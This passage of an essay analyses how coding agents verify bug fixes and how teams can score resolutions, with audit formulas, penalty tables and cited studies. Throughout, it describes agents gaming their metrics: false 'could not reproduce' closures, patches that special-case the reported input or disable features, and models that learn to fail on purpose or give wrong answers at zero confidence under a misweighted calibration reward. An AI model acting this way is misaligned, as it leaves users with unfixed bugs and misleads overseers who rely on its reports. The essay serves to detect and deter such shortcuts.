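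If the crash appears on neither version, the agent can test its set-up with a known bug. It can repeat its steps on an old version of the viewer with a crash that developers have since fixed, or on a version with a fault added on purpose. If that version doesn't crash, the steps can't support a closure.

The planted bug must depend on the same conditions as the reported one. A fault that crashes the viewer on every file would appear with the 5 MB sample and give false confidence. A fault that triggers above 2 GB on any system would reveal that the test file was too small, but not that the operating system was wrong. The best control would be an earlier bug that affected large files only on Windows, if the project has one. Such controls would also let a team roughly estimate how often its agent reproduces real bugs. The team needs that rate to work out how likely an unreproduced bug is to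 be real. Nobody seems to have measured how many false closures these controls would prevent.

When version 4.1 crashes and the current version doesn't, the agent should look for the change that stopped the crash. Version-control tools can test the midpoint between a version with the bug and one without it, then repeat this on the half that contains the change. Searching 1,000 changes takes about ten tests. If a developer replaced the 32-bit number with a 64-bit one, the agent can close the report and cite that change. If somebody only turned off the preview that loaded the whole file, the crash may return when a user turns the preview back on.

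When a report leaves out an important detail, the program may supply it. In the Android experiment by Saha and colleagues, language models that rewrote the reports without information about the app raised the reproduction rate to at most 53.3%, 15 points below the tool that filled in missing steps from a map of the app's screens. Only the reporter can supply other details, such as whether the log file is on a network drive. The agent can ask a specific question, such as "I opened a 3 GB file in version 4.1 on Windows 11 without a crash; is yours on a network drive?" This is easier to answer than a general request for more information, and it lets the reporter correct the agent's test.

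If the reporter doesn't reply and the crash still hasn't appeared, the report should be marked "unconfirmed". Bugzilla has that status for new reports, and on GitHub a team can leave the issue open with a label. The agent's record may save the next person some work, but the bug report should not count as resolved. Otherwise an agent could raise its count by marking reports "unconfirmed", just as it could with "could not reproduce".

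### A test that fails on the old code

When an agent changes the code and claims a fix, the basic evidence is a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code. The failure shows that the test can detect a problem, and the pass shows that the change made a difference.

Agents often run only the second half of this check. In *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) took 3,730 checks that GPT-5.6 Sol had run while working on 110 tasks and reran them on the original code. Of the 2,548 passing checks they could compare, 46.0% gave no information about the bug, for example because they also passed on the code that still contained it. Opening the 5 MB log file would be such a check. In 23.8% of ordinary runs, the agent submitted a patch with no better evidence than checks like these.

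Replaying the checks took a median of 11 seconds per run. Automatically sending the agent the results reduced the share of runs that ended without useful evidence by 7.8 percentage points compared with a plain reminder to consider the evidence, but did not detectably change the number of successful repairs. The reduction was smaller than the 10 points Xu and Wu had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. With another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, the reminder worked by itself and the replay added no detectable benefit. A team could adopt a stricter rule than the one Xu and Wu tested and refuse to count a fix until at least one check fails on the old code.

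That rule requires a suitable test, which is hard to write before anyone has fixed the bug. In *Agentic Bug Reproduction for Effective Automated Program Repair at Google*, Cheng, Tufano and colleagues (2025) had an agent try to write such tests for 80 bugs that Google's developers had already fixed. The agent received the faulty files and had 20 attempts per bug. It wrote at least one test that failed on the old code for 85% of the bugs, but it wrote one that also passed with the developers' fix for only 28%. A failing test may have nothing to do with the bug. For example, a test for the log viewer that looks for its 3 GB file in the wrong folder will fail both before and after a perfect fix.

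A working test also helps an agent repair the bug. When Cheng and colleagues gave Google's repair agent a working test for each of 23 bugs, it found fixes that passed the developers' hidden tests for 17 of them, compared with 13 without the extra tests. This is a best case, because the researchers had used the developers' fixes to select the working tests.

Unreliable tests can still be useful in large numbers. The researchers ran each patch against all the generated tests that had failed on the old code. When they accepted only patches that passed at least 10% of these tests, 90% of the accepted patches were good, but they also rejected about 40% of all the good patches. Such a low threshold can work because a test that fails for an irrelevant reason will usually fail with every patch, so passing even one or two tests is a good sign.

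A test may fail before the fix, pass after it and still misclassify many other patches. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, had agents write tests for 619 tasks and ran them on 82,579 patches. One task concerned the web server Caddy, which wouldn't start if a setting listed more than one network address. GPT-5.6 Sol's test failed on the old code and passed with the reference patch. But it didn't check the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, and it required an error for an empty setting, which nobody had requested. The test rejected only 66% of the wrong patches and accepted only 49% of the correct ones.

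Across all tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 88.6% of wrong patches and accepted 50.2% of correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8's tests rejected 74.1% of wrong patches and accepted 76.5% of correct ones. If 60 of 100 patches were correct, GPT-5.6 Sol's tests would accept about 30 correct patches and at most 5 wrong ones, while Opus 4.8's would accept about 46 correct and at most 10 wrong. Which is better depends on whether a false closure harms the team more than a rejected correct fix. These figures may be too pessimistic for ordinary bugs, because Lu and colleagues left out tasks that most agents could easily reproduce.

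### Beyond the reported file

Suppose the test for the log viewer opens a 3 GB file on Windows and passes if the program doesn't crash. It would also pass after any of the three changes that Le and colleagues list as ways to satisfy a crash test without a proper repair: treating the reported input as a special case, returning from the function before it reaches the crash, or disabling the feature.

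Testing with more files makes such patches easier to catch. A tester could use files one byte below 2 GB, exactly 2 GB, 3.5 GB and 5 GB, and require the last line of each to appear on the screen. The agent shouldn't see these files in advance, or it could special-case them too. The 5 GB file is especially useful because a 32-bit number wraps around to zero at 4 GB. The old viewer therefore reads the file's size as 1 GB, opens it without crashing and leaves out four fifths of the log without warning.

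The tester should also run the old and new code on everything that used to work and ask for an explanation of any difference in the results. PatchDiff compares an agent's patch with the developers' fix, but an open report has no such fix, so the tester has to compare the patch with the old code instead. Some differences will be improvements, and a person may have to decide which.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) measured how many of 484 wrong patches extra tests could catch. All 484 had passed the existing tests in a training collection. The researchers added tests that passed on both the original code and the reference patch but failed on a wrong patch. These caught 264 of the patches, or 55%. A model reviewed 30 of the rejections and judged all of them correct. The method is harder to use on an open bug report, because there is no reference patch to show that a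 new test is fair. Even with reference patches, the researchers could not add tests to 81 of the affected tasks, mostly because they had no other correct patch to try the tests on.

### A cause that makes predictions

An agent that claims a fix should also state the cause, because a stated cause predicts other failures. If the viewer stores sizes in 32 bits, then a 5 GB file should lose most of its contents, and searching should fail beyond 2 GB if the search function stores its position the same way. The tester can check both predictions on the old code. If the agent instead blames a lack of memory, the crash should disappear on a machine with more memory. If the crash remains, the explanation is wrong, even if the patch stops it.

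The table compares these checks on five faulty patches. The last one removes the cause but breaks something else.

| Patch | 3 GB file doesn't crash | Hidden files of other sizes | Comparison with the old code | Failures predicted by the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats a 3 GB file as a special case | Misses | Catches | Misses | Catches |
| Shows an empty window if the size is negative | Misses | Catches | Misses | Catches |
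| Refuses every file over 1 GB | Misses | Catches | Catches | Catches |
| Corrects the size for opening files but not for searching them | Misses | Misses | Misses | Catches |
| Corrects the size everywhere but can no longer load old bookmarks | Misses | Misses | Catches | Misses |

*Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues, 2026) presents FORECAST, a tool that automatically gathers evidence about a bug's cause. It needs a failing test to start and works in three steps.

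1. It runs the failing test and some passing tests that use the same code, and records the values, conditions and function calls in each run.
2. In each function that both kinds of run reach, it looks for the condition that best separates the failing runs from the passing ones.
3. It puts up to ten of these differences in order of execution and adds the list to the bug report.

For the log viewer, the list might start with "the size is below zero" and end with the failed request for memory. FORECAST scores each condition with a standard measure of correlation:

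(*tp* × *tn* − *fp* × *fn*) / √((*tp* + *fp*)(*tp* + *fn*)(*tn* + *fp*)(*tn* + *fn*)).

Here *tp* is the number of failing observations in which the condition holds, and *fn* is the number in which it doesn't. *fp* and *tn* are the same counts for passing observations. The score is 1 if the condition holds in every failing observation and no passing one. In the study, 91% of the lists contained a perfect score, but the typical bug had only one failing test, and a single failing run can differ from the passing runs in many ways unrelated to the bug.

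Agents resolved many more tasks with the lists. Five agents attempted 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench. Running on Claude Haiku 4.5, they resolved 48.5% of the tasks without the lists and 70.9% with them. On Qwen3.5, the rate rose from 31.2% to 56.1%. A list had to match the bug to help much. In an experiment with Qwen3.5, one agent resolved an average of 118 tasks without a list, 198 with the right one and 119 with a list from a different bug in the same project. Computing a list took a median of 40 minutes of machine time, and nearly 11 hours in the slowest case. But with Haiku 4.5, the model's cost per resolved task fell from $0.85 to $0.49.

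This is good evidence that a diagnosis leads to more fixes, but not that it prevents shallow ones. Smytzek and colleagues compared two samples of 50 passing patches with the developers' fixes and judged 43 correct in one sample and 45 in the other. For the 56 sampled tasks that the agent resolved both with and without a list, 48 patches were correct with the list and 47 without it. One researcher made these judgements and knew whether each patch was made with a list. The researchers built the lists from the developers' tests, which an agent with an open bug report wouldn't have.

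A list also doesn't prove what caused the failure. FORECAST only detects differences, and about half the lists in the two samples contained nothing close to the fault. To test a cause, an agent has to change it and see what happens. On Linux, it could open the 5 MB file and set the size to −1,073,741,824, the value that Windows calculates for a 3 GB file. If the viewer then crashes in the same place, a negative size is enough to cause the crash.

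### Why the closer needs a separate verifier

Whoever closes a report shouldn't be the only one to verify the closure. An agent that earns credit for closing reports has a reason to accept weak evidence. Even without that incentive, it may repeat its mistake when it checks its own work, as Saha and colleagues' agent usually did.

A second agent helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose two agents each fail to reproduce 40% of real bugs. Both will miss a given bug 16% of the time if their failures are independent, but 40% of the time if they always fail on the same bugs. In the second case, their agreement makes the closure look better founded than it is. For example, a second model that reads "opened the sample file, no crash" in the log may agree with the first if neither accounts for the smaller number used on Windows.

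In one example from Google's filters, the repair and the review shared such a blind spot. According to a bug report, a program should drop the decimal point from amounts only when a user had chosen to "burn" points. The repair agent dropped it everywhere. To judge the patch, another model call wrote a specification for a correct fix, but it also ignored the restriction, and the filter accepted the patch. Cambronero and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro for both the repair and the review. The specification was also based on the files the agent had chosen to edit, so the review started from the agent's diagnosis of where the problem was.

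The reviewer still accepted fewer wrong patches with a specification (28%) than without one (64%). The team could reduce that rate further by accepting only the patches the reviewer was most confident in, but then it rejected more good ones.

| Patches accepted | Wrong patches that get through | Correct patches that get through | Success rate when Google also filters out hard bugs | Bugs left, out of 174 |
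|---|---|---|---|---|
| All that the reviewer approves | 28% | 54% | 29% | 33 |
| Most confident quarter | 13% | 36% | 35% | 25 |
| Most confident tenth | 4% | 16% | 53% | 12 |

At the strictest setting, the filter rejects 84% of correct patches, so a rejection is weak evidence that the bug remains. The team should withhold credit for a rejected patch until someone has checked it another way, rather than record a failed repair.

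The reviewer also helped less when a good test was available. On 50 bugs that came with a reproduction test, half of the patches that passed the test were acceptable, and the strictest filter raised this to 62%. A developer who looked at four unfiltered patches had a 74% chance of seeing an acceptable one.

To keep the second check independent, the verifier should start from the bug report and choose its own files and machine before reading the first agent's explanation. Xu and Wu cite a finding by Konstantinou and co-workers that tests written after seeing a faulty program catch fewer faults than tests written independently. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) examines how independence also depends on whether the agent could see the tests, received repeated feedback from them, or saw them during training. Using a different model may help, but a weaker model that opens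 a 3 GB file on Windows is a better verifier here than a stronger one that only reads the log.

The verifier should have to demonstrate its objections too. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* had models from two families judge each patch without seeing the reference patch or the tests, and they had to support a verdict of "incorrect" with a script that showed the failure. For 172 patches, both said "incorrect" but the researchers had no failure from an actual run, so they left those patches undetermined. A team can apply the same rule to objections from people. A maintainer who doubts the log viewer's fix can attach a file that still fails to open, and the agent or another developer can try to open it in both versions.

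## How should resolutions be scored so that shortcuts do not pay?

Thorough checks take time, so a team can usually run them on only some closures. Spot checks can still remove the incentive for false closures if each one caught lowers the agent's score enough. The penalty must be larger when the team catches a smaller share of false closures or when the shortcut saves more time.

### The audit condition

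Suppose every closure earns 1 point. The team audits some closures, and it catches a false one with probability *q*. The agent then loses the point and pays a further penalty of *F* points. On average, a false closure is worth

(1 − *q*) × 1 − *q* × *F* = 1 − *q*(1 + *F*).

Let *t_c* be the hours a false closure takes and *t_f* the hours a true fix takes. If hours are scarce, the agent does best by earning the most points per hour. A false closure then pays less than a true fix when

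(1 − *q*(1 + *F*)) / *t_c* < 1 / *t_f*,

which rearranges to

*q*(1 + *F*) > 1 − *t_c* / *t_f*.

In the 100-hour example, a false closure takes 12 minutes and a true fix takes 5 hours, so the right side is 1 − 0.2/5 = 0.96. A shallow fix takes an hour, which lowers the right side to 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. The table gives the penalty needed to deter each shortcut.

| Chance of catching the shortcut | Penalty needed for false closures | Penalty needed for shallow fixes |
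|---|---|---|
| 3% | above 31 | above 25.7 |
| 10% | above 8.6 | above 7 |
| 25% | above 2.8 | above 2.2 |
| 50% | above 0.9 | above 0.6 |

A shallow fix is often harder to recognise than a false closure, so the two columns will rarely apply at the same chance of detection.

A team that only takes back the point for a false closure (*F* = 0) has to catch more than 96% of false closures to deter shortcuts. Next.js reopens a report when its author objects. If a team relied on such objections and only cancelled the credit, nearly everyone with a wrongly closed report would have to come back and complain.

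If the agent can't fix a bug at all, its alternative to a shortcut is to leave the report open, which earns nothing. The left side of the condition then has to exceed 1, so a 10% chance of detection needs a penalty above 9. A team rarely knows in advance which bugs its agent can't fix, so it should use this higher penalty.

Frequent audits with modest penalties give the agent much more to learn from than rare audits with huge penalties, although in theory the two work equally well. If the team catches 3% of false closures, an agent can make 30 of them and still have a 40% chance of never being penalised. If the team catches 10%, that chance is about 4%. Training or selection based on a small batch of work could easily favour an agent whose false closures weren't caught.

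### What a mistaken audit costs an honest agent

Suppose an auditor also mistakenly rejects 5% of the honest closures it examines, and the agent loses its point and incurs the penalty each time. The damage depends on whether the team catches so few false closures because it examines a small sample carefully or because it examines everything with a poor check.

| Chance of catching a false closure | Penalty | Cost to an honest closure: careful audit of a sample | Cost to an honest closure: poor check of every closure |
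|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.6 | 0.048 points | 0.48 points |
| 3% | 31 | 0.048 points | 1.6 points |

In the careful version, the auditor examines one closure in ten and recognises every false one. An honest closure has a 0.5% chance of being wrongly rejected and losing 9.6 points, so it loses 0.048 points on average. Auditing fewer closures doesn't change that average, because the larger penalty exactly offsets the smaller risk.

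In the poor version, an automatic check runs on every closure, flags 10% of the false ones and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. An honest closure then loses almost half its value. If the check flags only 3% of the false ones, an honest closure has negative value, and an agent that learns from its score would stop closing reports. A team with little time is therefore better off auditing fewer closures than auditing each one less carefully.

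### Careless closures need a larger penalty

The audit condition deters an agent that knows the bug is still there, but most false closures may come from agents that aren't sure. If an agent reproduces 60% of real bugs in a tracker where 70% of reports are real, there is a 52% chance that a bug it fails to reproduce is gone. With penalties set just high enough to meet the condition, closing such a report earns 0.54 points on average, so the agent scores best by closing all of them.

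If *p* is the chance that a closure is correct, the closure is worth 1 − (1 − *p*)*q*(1 + *F*) on average. That is above zero only when

*p* > 1 − 1 / (*q*(1 + *F*)).

To make closing worthwhile only at 90% confidence or higher, the team has to raise *q*(1 + *F*) to 10. The penalty must then be 9 if audits catch every false closure, or 99 if they catch one in ten. The higher standard also penalizes honest agents more. With a penalty of 9 and an audit that wrongly rejects 5% of honest closures, each honest closure loses half a point on average.

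Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, consider the case in which every answer is checked. They point out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing always improves the expected score. They propose a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for errors, so that answering improves the expected score only when the model's confidence is above *t*, and they want the question to state the penalty.

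In a test of this on 4,326 factual questions, four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, declined to answer more often as the stated penalty for wrong answers rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four still scored below zero, so they would have done better by answering nothing. A coding agent told about a penalty for false closures might similarly become more careful, but not careful enough.

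The same experiment shows how a scoring rule can affect which agent a team chooses. Kalai and colleagues added a safeguard that has the model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagree. This reduced errors but also reduced correct answers, so a team that ranked models by accuracy would have rejected it. Under the stated penalties, the safeguard raised every model's score. The models answered trivia questions and only read about the penalties rather than training on them, so the experiment supports the principle but doesn't test it on bug reports.

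### Why reopenings can't replace audits

Waiting for complaints takes less work than auditing closures. A team can withhold credit for a closure until, say, 30 days have passed without a reopening. This catches many obvious failures, since people who dispute a wrong assessment often do so within a day. But 30 days without a complaint doesn't prove that a closure was correct, since some reporters give up and others hesitate to argue. A confident closing comment could discourage reporters further, even if it is false.

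Other reporters file a new report instead of reopening the old one. The first closure then counts as a success, and the agent gets another report to close. An agent that falsely closes both earns 2 points in 24 minutes for a bug it never properly investigated.

Reopenings can also count against good work. According to *Anvaya* (2015), a study of how reports move through issue trackers, even a verified bug may be reopened when useful new information arrives. *Debt-Prone Bugs* (2017) notes that a reopened report in Mozilla's tracker can refer either to the incomplete fix or to a new bug that the first one caused. *Issue Tracking Ecosystems* (2025) lists poor fixes, poor testing and changes in a bug's scope among the causes of reopening. It adds that some projects never use a REOPENED status, so counting their reopenings requires reconstructing them from each report's history.

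A reopening is therefore a good reason to audit a closure, but not to penalise it automatically. Nobody seems to have measured how often reporters of wrongly closed bugs give up or file a new report, and a team would need that figure to convert its reopening rate into an error rate.

### Companies that charge per resolution

Customer-service agents already work under a scoring rule of this kind, with money in place of points. They answer customers' questions rather than fix bugs, but their vendors have had to decide how to interpret a customer's silence.

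One of them is Fin, an agent whose maker was called Intercom until it took the agent's name. Salesforce (2026) announced in June that it had agreed to buy the company for about $3.6 billion. Fin charges $0.99 for each resolution, and its terms cover these cases:

| What the customer does | Charge |
|---|---|
| Writes that the answer helped | $0.99 |
| Says nothing for 24 hours after an answer | $0.99 |
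| Leaves in frustration without asking for more help | $0.99 |
| Says nothing after Fin asks a clarifying question | None |
| Asks for a person | None |
| Comes back to the same conversation for more help | Fin takes the charge off the bill |

Fin calls a resolution inferred from the customer's silence an "assumed resolution". The assumption is reasonable for simple questions, because someone who has learned how to change a password has no reason to write again. It is weaker for software faults, because someone whose program crashes once a month can't tell within 24 hours whether the advice worked.

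The last row is a form of delayed credit with no penalty, like a reopening that cancels a point. Fin's deduction has no time limit and applies even in a later billing period. But it applies only when the customer returns to the same conversation, and a customer who has lost patience may start a new one or phone instead.

Under the rule for clarifying questions, if the customer never replies, the vendor earns $0.99 when its agent has given an answer and nothing when it has asked a question. A vendor that tuned its agent only for revenue would therefore make it guess more and ask less. Applied to bug reports, the same rule would reward an agent for closing a vague report instead of asking which version the user has.

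Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* describes another case, which applies to businesses that use Fin inside Intercom's own software. A person asks for human help, Fin's settings require it to collect some information first, and the person stops replying. The conversation counts as resolved, and the business pays for it.

None of this shows that Fin's maker exploits the terms. By default, its agent passes frustrated customers to a person, and the maker earns nothing for those conversations. A business that finds too many false resolutions on its bill can also cancel. The risk of cancellation penalizes false resolutions beyond the lost $0.99, but only if the business checks the conversations.

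Zendesk, a competitor, adds such a check itself. Under terms from before May 2026, Zendesk counted a bot conversation as resolved after 72 hours of inactivity only if an AI evaluation had found the reply relevant. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) then divided resolutions into "contained" ones, which the agent handled with no human involvement or follow-up, and "verified" ones, which also have signals that the outcome was complete and satisfactory. Zendesk charges only for verified resolutions.

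Zendesk's headline resolution rate used to include only verified resolutions. It now also includes contained ones, and Zendesk warns customers that the rate may rise. Suppose that of 100 conversations, 35 are verified and 25 are contained. The change raises the rate from 35% to 60%, although the agent is no better. A similar change of definition could mislead a team that compares coding agents by resolved count.

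Zendesk's check also has limits. Zendesk says a language model reads the text of the conversation. This can detect an irrelevant answer, but it can't confirm whether the customer's problem has gone away.

A rule that treats silence as resolution can also fail when the company is the one that hasn't replied. A customer commenting on Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions* described tickets that arrived before a weekend. By the time staff answered on Monday, more than 72 hours later, the system had tagged the tickets as automated resolutions because nobody had written anything publicly. In a test with about 100 tickets, the commenter judged that about 30% had not been resolved automatically. One customer's account of one feature can't establish an error rate for the industry.

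### Changing what earns credit

Instead of relying on penalties alone, a team can change which closures earn points and how many. The table compares seven designs.

| Design | What it corrects | How an agent could still gain from a shortcut | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate counts per resolution | "Could not reproduce" no longer passes for a fix | Submit a token patch and mark the report FIXED | Commercial use in customer service |
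| Credit for fixes only | False closures earn nothing | Make shallow fixes, or patch code that already works | Argument; experiments with prompts show the risk of needless patches |
| Credit after a reopening window | Failures that users notice and report quickly | Close reports whose authors rarely object | Use at Next.js and in customer service |
| Random audits | False closures that nobody disputes | Learn which tests the auditor always runs | Argument, from the audit condition |
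| Weights for severity | Neglect of serious bugs in favour of trivial ones | Influence the severity rating | Argument |
| Scoring of stated confidence | Weak closures presented as certain | Give a useless answer with 0% confidence, if the confidence score weighs too much | Experiments on questions and mathematics |
| Tracking new reports of the same failure | Refiled bugs and many shallow fixes | Remove the error message and leave the fault | Argument |

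**Separate counts** for each kind of closure are the easiest improvement to make, because the tracker already stores the resolution. They are more useful if each kind earns credit in proportion to the honest work it needs. Suppose a well-founded "could not reproduce" takes an hour, a fifth of the time for a true fix. If it earns 0.2 points and a fix earns 1, the agent has no reason to prefer either. The smaller credit also makes false closures much easier to deter. If the team catches 10% of them, the penalty has to exceed only 1.4 points, instead of the 8.6 needed when the closure earns a full point.

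**Giving credit only for fixes** removes the reward for false closures but causes problems with reports that need no fix. If the bug is already gone, an agent can edit an unrelated line and claim a fix, because every test of the reported behaviour will pass. Requiring a test that fails on the old code prevents this, since no valid test of the reported behaviour can fail where that behaviour already works. But the agent still gets no credit for correctly closing such a report, so these reports are likely to pile up.

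If points for resolved bugs are weighted by severity, the penalty for a false closure should be too. Suppose a report of lost data is worth 10 points and a misaligned button 1, while the penalty is 9 for either and the team catches one false closure in ten. Falsely closing the button report earns nothing on average (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9), but falsely closing the report of lost data earns 8.1 points, so the more harmful shortcut earns more. Multiplying the penalty by the same weight removes this advantage. Someone other than the agent should also set the severity before the work starts, or the agent could downgrade the bugs it is about to close.

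**Tracking repeated failures** means counting later reports and crash logs that match a closed report, even if they have a new report number. It would catch the user who files again, and the shallow fix to the calendar's import screen once the week view crashes from the same cause. It would miss the user whose event silently disappears. Popular features attract more repeats than obscure ones, so the raw count is an unfair score unless the team adjusts for how many people use the feature. In its marketing, Zendesk makes a similar claim about billing, that a business never pays twice for the same issue if the customer comes back within 72 hours.

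### Scoring an agent's confidence

An agent that flags doubtful closures is more useful than one that sounds equally sure of everything, because the team can audit the doubtful ones first. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, gives the agent a reason to report its confidence honestly. The agent states its confidence *c* that a closure is correct, and the penalty is (*c* − 1)² if the closure is correct and *c*² if it is wrong.

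Take again the closure with a 52% chance of being correct. If the agent claims 95% confidence, its expected penalty is

0.52 × (0.95 − 1)² + 0.48 × 0.95² = 0.43.

If it states 52%, the expected penalty is

0.52 × (0.52 − 1)² + 0.48 × 0.52² = 0.25.

An agent gets the lowest average penalty by reporting the true probability that its closure is correct. If a correct closure also earns 1 point, the agent that reports this probability averages 0.52 − 0.25 = 0.27 points, and the one that overstates it averages 0.09.

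This makes the agent report its confidence in a hasty closure honestly, but the agent still scores more by rushing. At 12 minutes each, hasty closures worth 0.27 points earn 1.35 points an hour, compared with 0.2 for proper fixes. Accepting only closures with at least 90% confidence would give the agent a new reason to exaggerate. By claiming exactly 90%, it would average 0.13 points for a closure that would otherwise earn nothing. The minimum confidence has to come from penalties large enough that a doubtful closure loses points on average.

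Giving a point for a correct answer and subtracting a Brier penalty has worked in training, though on question answering rather than bug reports. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the paragraphs. When rewarded only for correct answers, the model answered 63.0% correctly, and its stated confidence was off by an average of 37 percentage points. With the Brier term added, it answered 62.1% correctly, and the confidence error fell to 3 points. On types of question it hadn't trained on, the error was 21 points with the Brier term and 46 without it.

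The balance between the two parts matters. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model only for its Brier score, and its accuracy fell to almost zero. The model had learned to give wrong answers with 0% confidence, which earns a perfect score. A coding agent could do the same by submitting a useless patch and correctly predicting that it would fail.

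Tan and colleagues prove that the combined reward is safe only if the Brier penalty has a weight of at most 1. At a weight of 2, an honest answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*) on average, which is negative whenever *p* is below one half. The model then earns more by failing on purpose. In the experiment that resembled Damani's, accuracy fell by about half on the hardest questions, from 21% to 10%, and by about a sixth on the easiest, from 63% to 53%. On one set of mathematics problems accuracy collapsed completely, and on another it hardly changed. Agents already have the strongest incentive to avoid hard bugs, and a badly weighted confidence score could make that incentive stronger.

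In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, then asked another copy of each model how likely each finished patch was to be correct.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

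Rescaling the numbers could correct the averages, and for GPT-5.2 Codex it almost eliminated the error. But rescaling doesn't help a team distinguish good patches from bad ones. Given one correct and one incorrect patch, the model rated the correct one higher only 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports the somewhat more encouraging result that agents' stated confidence helps to rank cases, but it also advises against reading the numbers as probabilities.

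Asking the reviewing model to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the patch was correct, helped a little. Across the three models, the share of failed patches given at least 70% confidence fell from 72% to 45%, at roughly twice the cost. Kaddour and colleagues asked models for their confidence but didn't reward them for its accuracy, so whether Brier training would help coding agents is still open.

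### A scorecard for the hundred hours

In the 100-hour example, Agent A made 20 true fixes, while Agent B made 15 true fixes, 10 shallow fixes and 75 false closures. Their results show how several of these designs work together.

Suppose the team gives 1 point for a fix, 0.2 for a closure without one and nothing for a report left open. It audits one closure in five at random. The audit catches every false closure and half of the shallow fixes, but also wrongly rejects 5% of good work. For each rejection, the agent loses the credit for that closure and 9 more points. The table gives the average result.

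| Line | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Marked FIXED | 20 (20 points) | 25 (25 points) |
| Closed without a fix | 0 | 75 (15 points) |
| Left open | 80 (0 points) | 0 |
| Closures audited | 4 | 20 |
| Shallow fixes found | 0 | 1 (−10 points) |
| False closures found | 0 | 15 (−138 points) |
| Good fixes wrongly rejected | 0.2 (−2 points) | 0.15 (−1.5 points) |
| **Score** | **18** | **−109.5** |
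| Resolved count, for comparison | 20 | 100 |

The team should report the individual lines along with the score. They show that Agent B's problem is mainly false closures, which need a different remedy from bad patches. The team can report stated confidence, severity and new reports of the same failure on additional lines until it has enough data to decide how much weight to give each.

With these numbers, and leaving aside wrongful rejections, closing a report without a fix raises the agent's expected score only if it is at least 89% sure that the bug is gone. The agent that fails to reproduce four real bugs in ten would score better by leaving its unreproduced reports open or investigating further.

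The scorecard is weakest against shallow fixes. A shallow fix takes an hour, and it earns fewer points than an hour of proper work only if the auditor recognises more than 40% of the shallow fixes it examines. The extra tests in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* caught 55% of wrong patches, which leaves little margin, and the researchers had reference patches to help them. If an agent learned to write shallow fixes that the auditor usually missed, these would again be the best way to earn points.

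The scorecard also gives little credit for honest closures without a fix. Each is worth only 0.2 points, and wrongful rejections reduce that by 0.09 points on average. The team could reduce this loss by having a second auditor confirm every rejection. If the two auditors made independent mistakes, wrongful rejections would fall from 5% to 0.25% and the loss to less than 0.005 points. The second auditor would check only closures that the first rejected, which would add almost no work for Agent A but about 16 checks for Agent B. If each check took an hour, the team would spend about 36 hours auditing 100 hours of work. Most of that auditing would be for Agent B, which the team should probably stop using.
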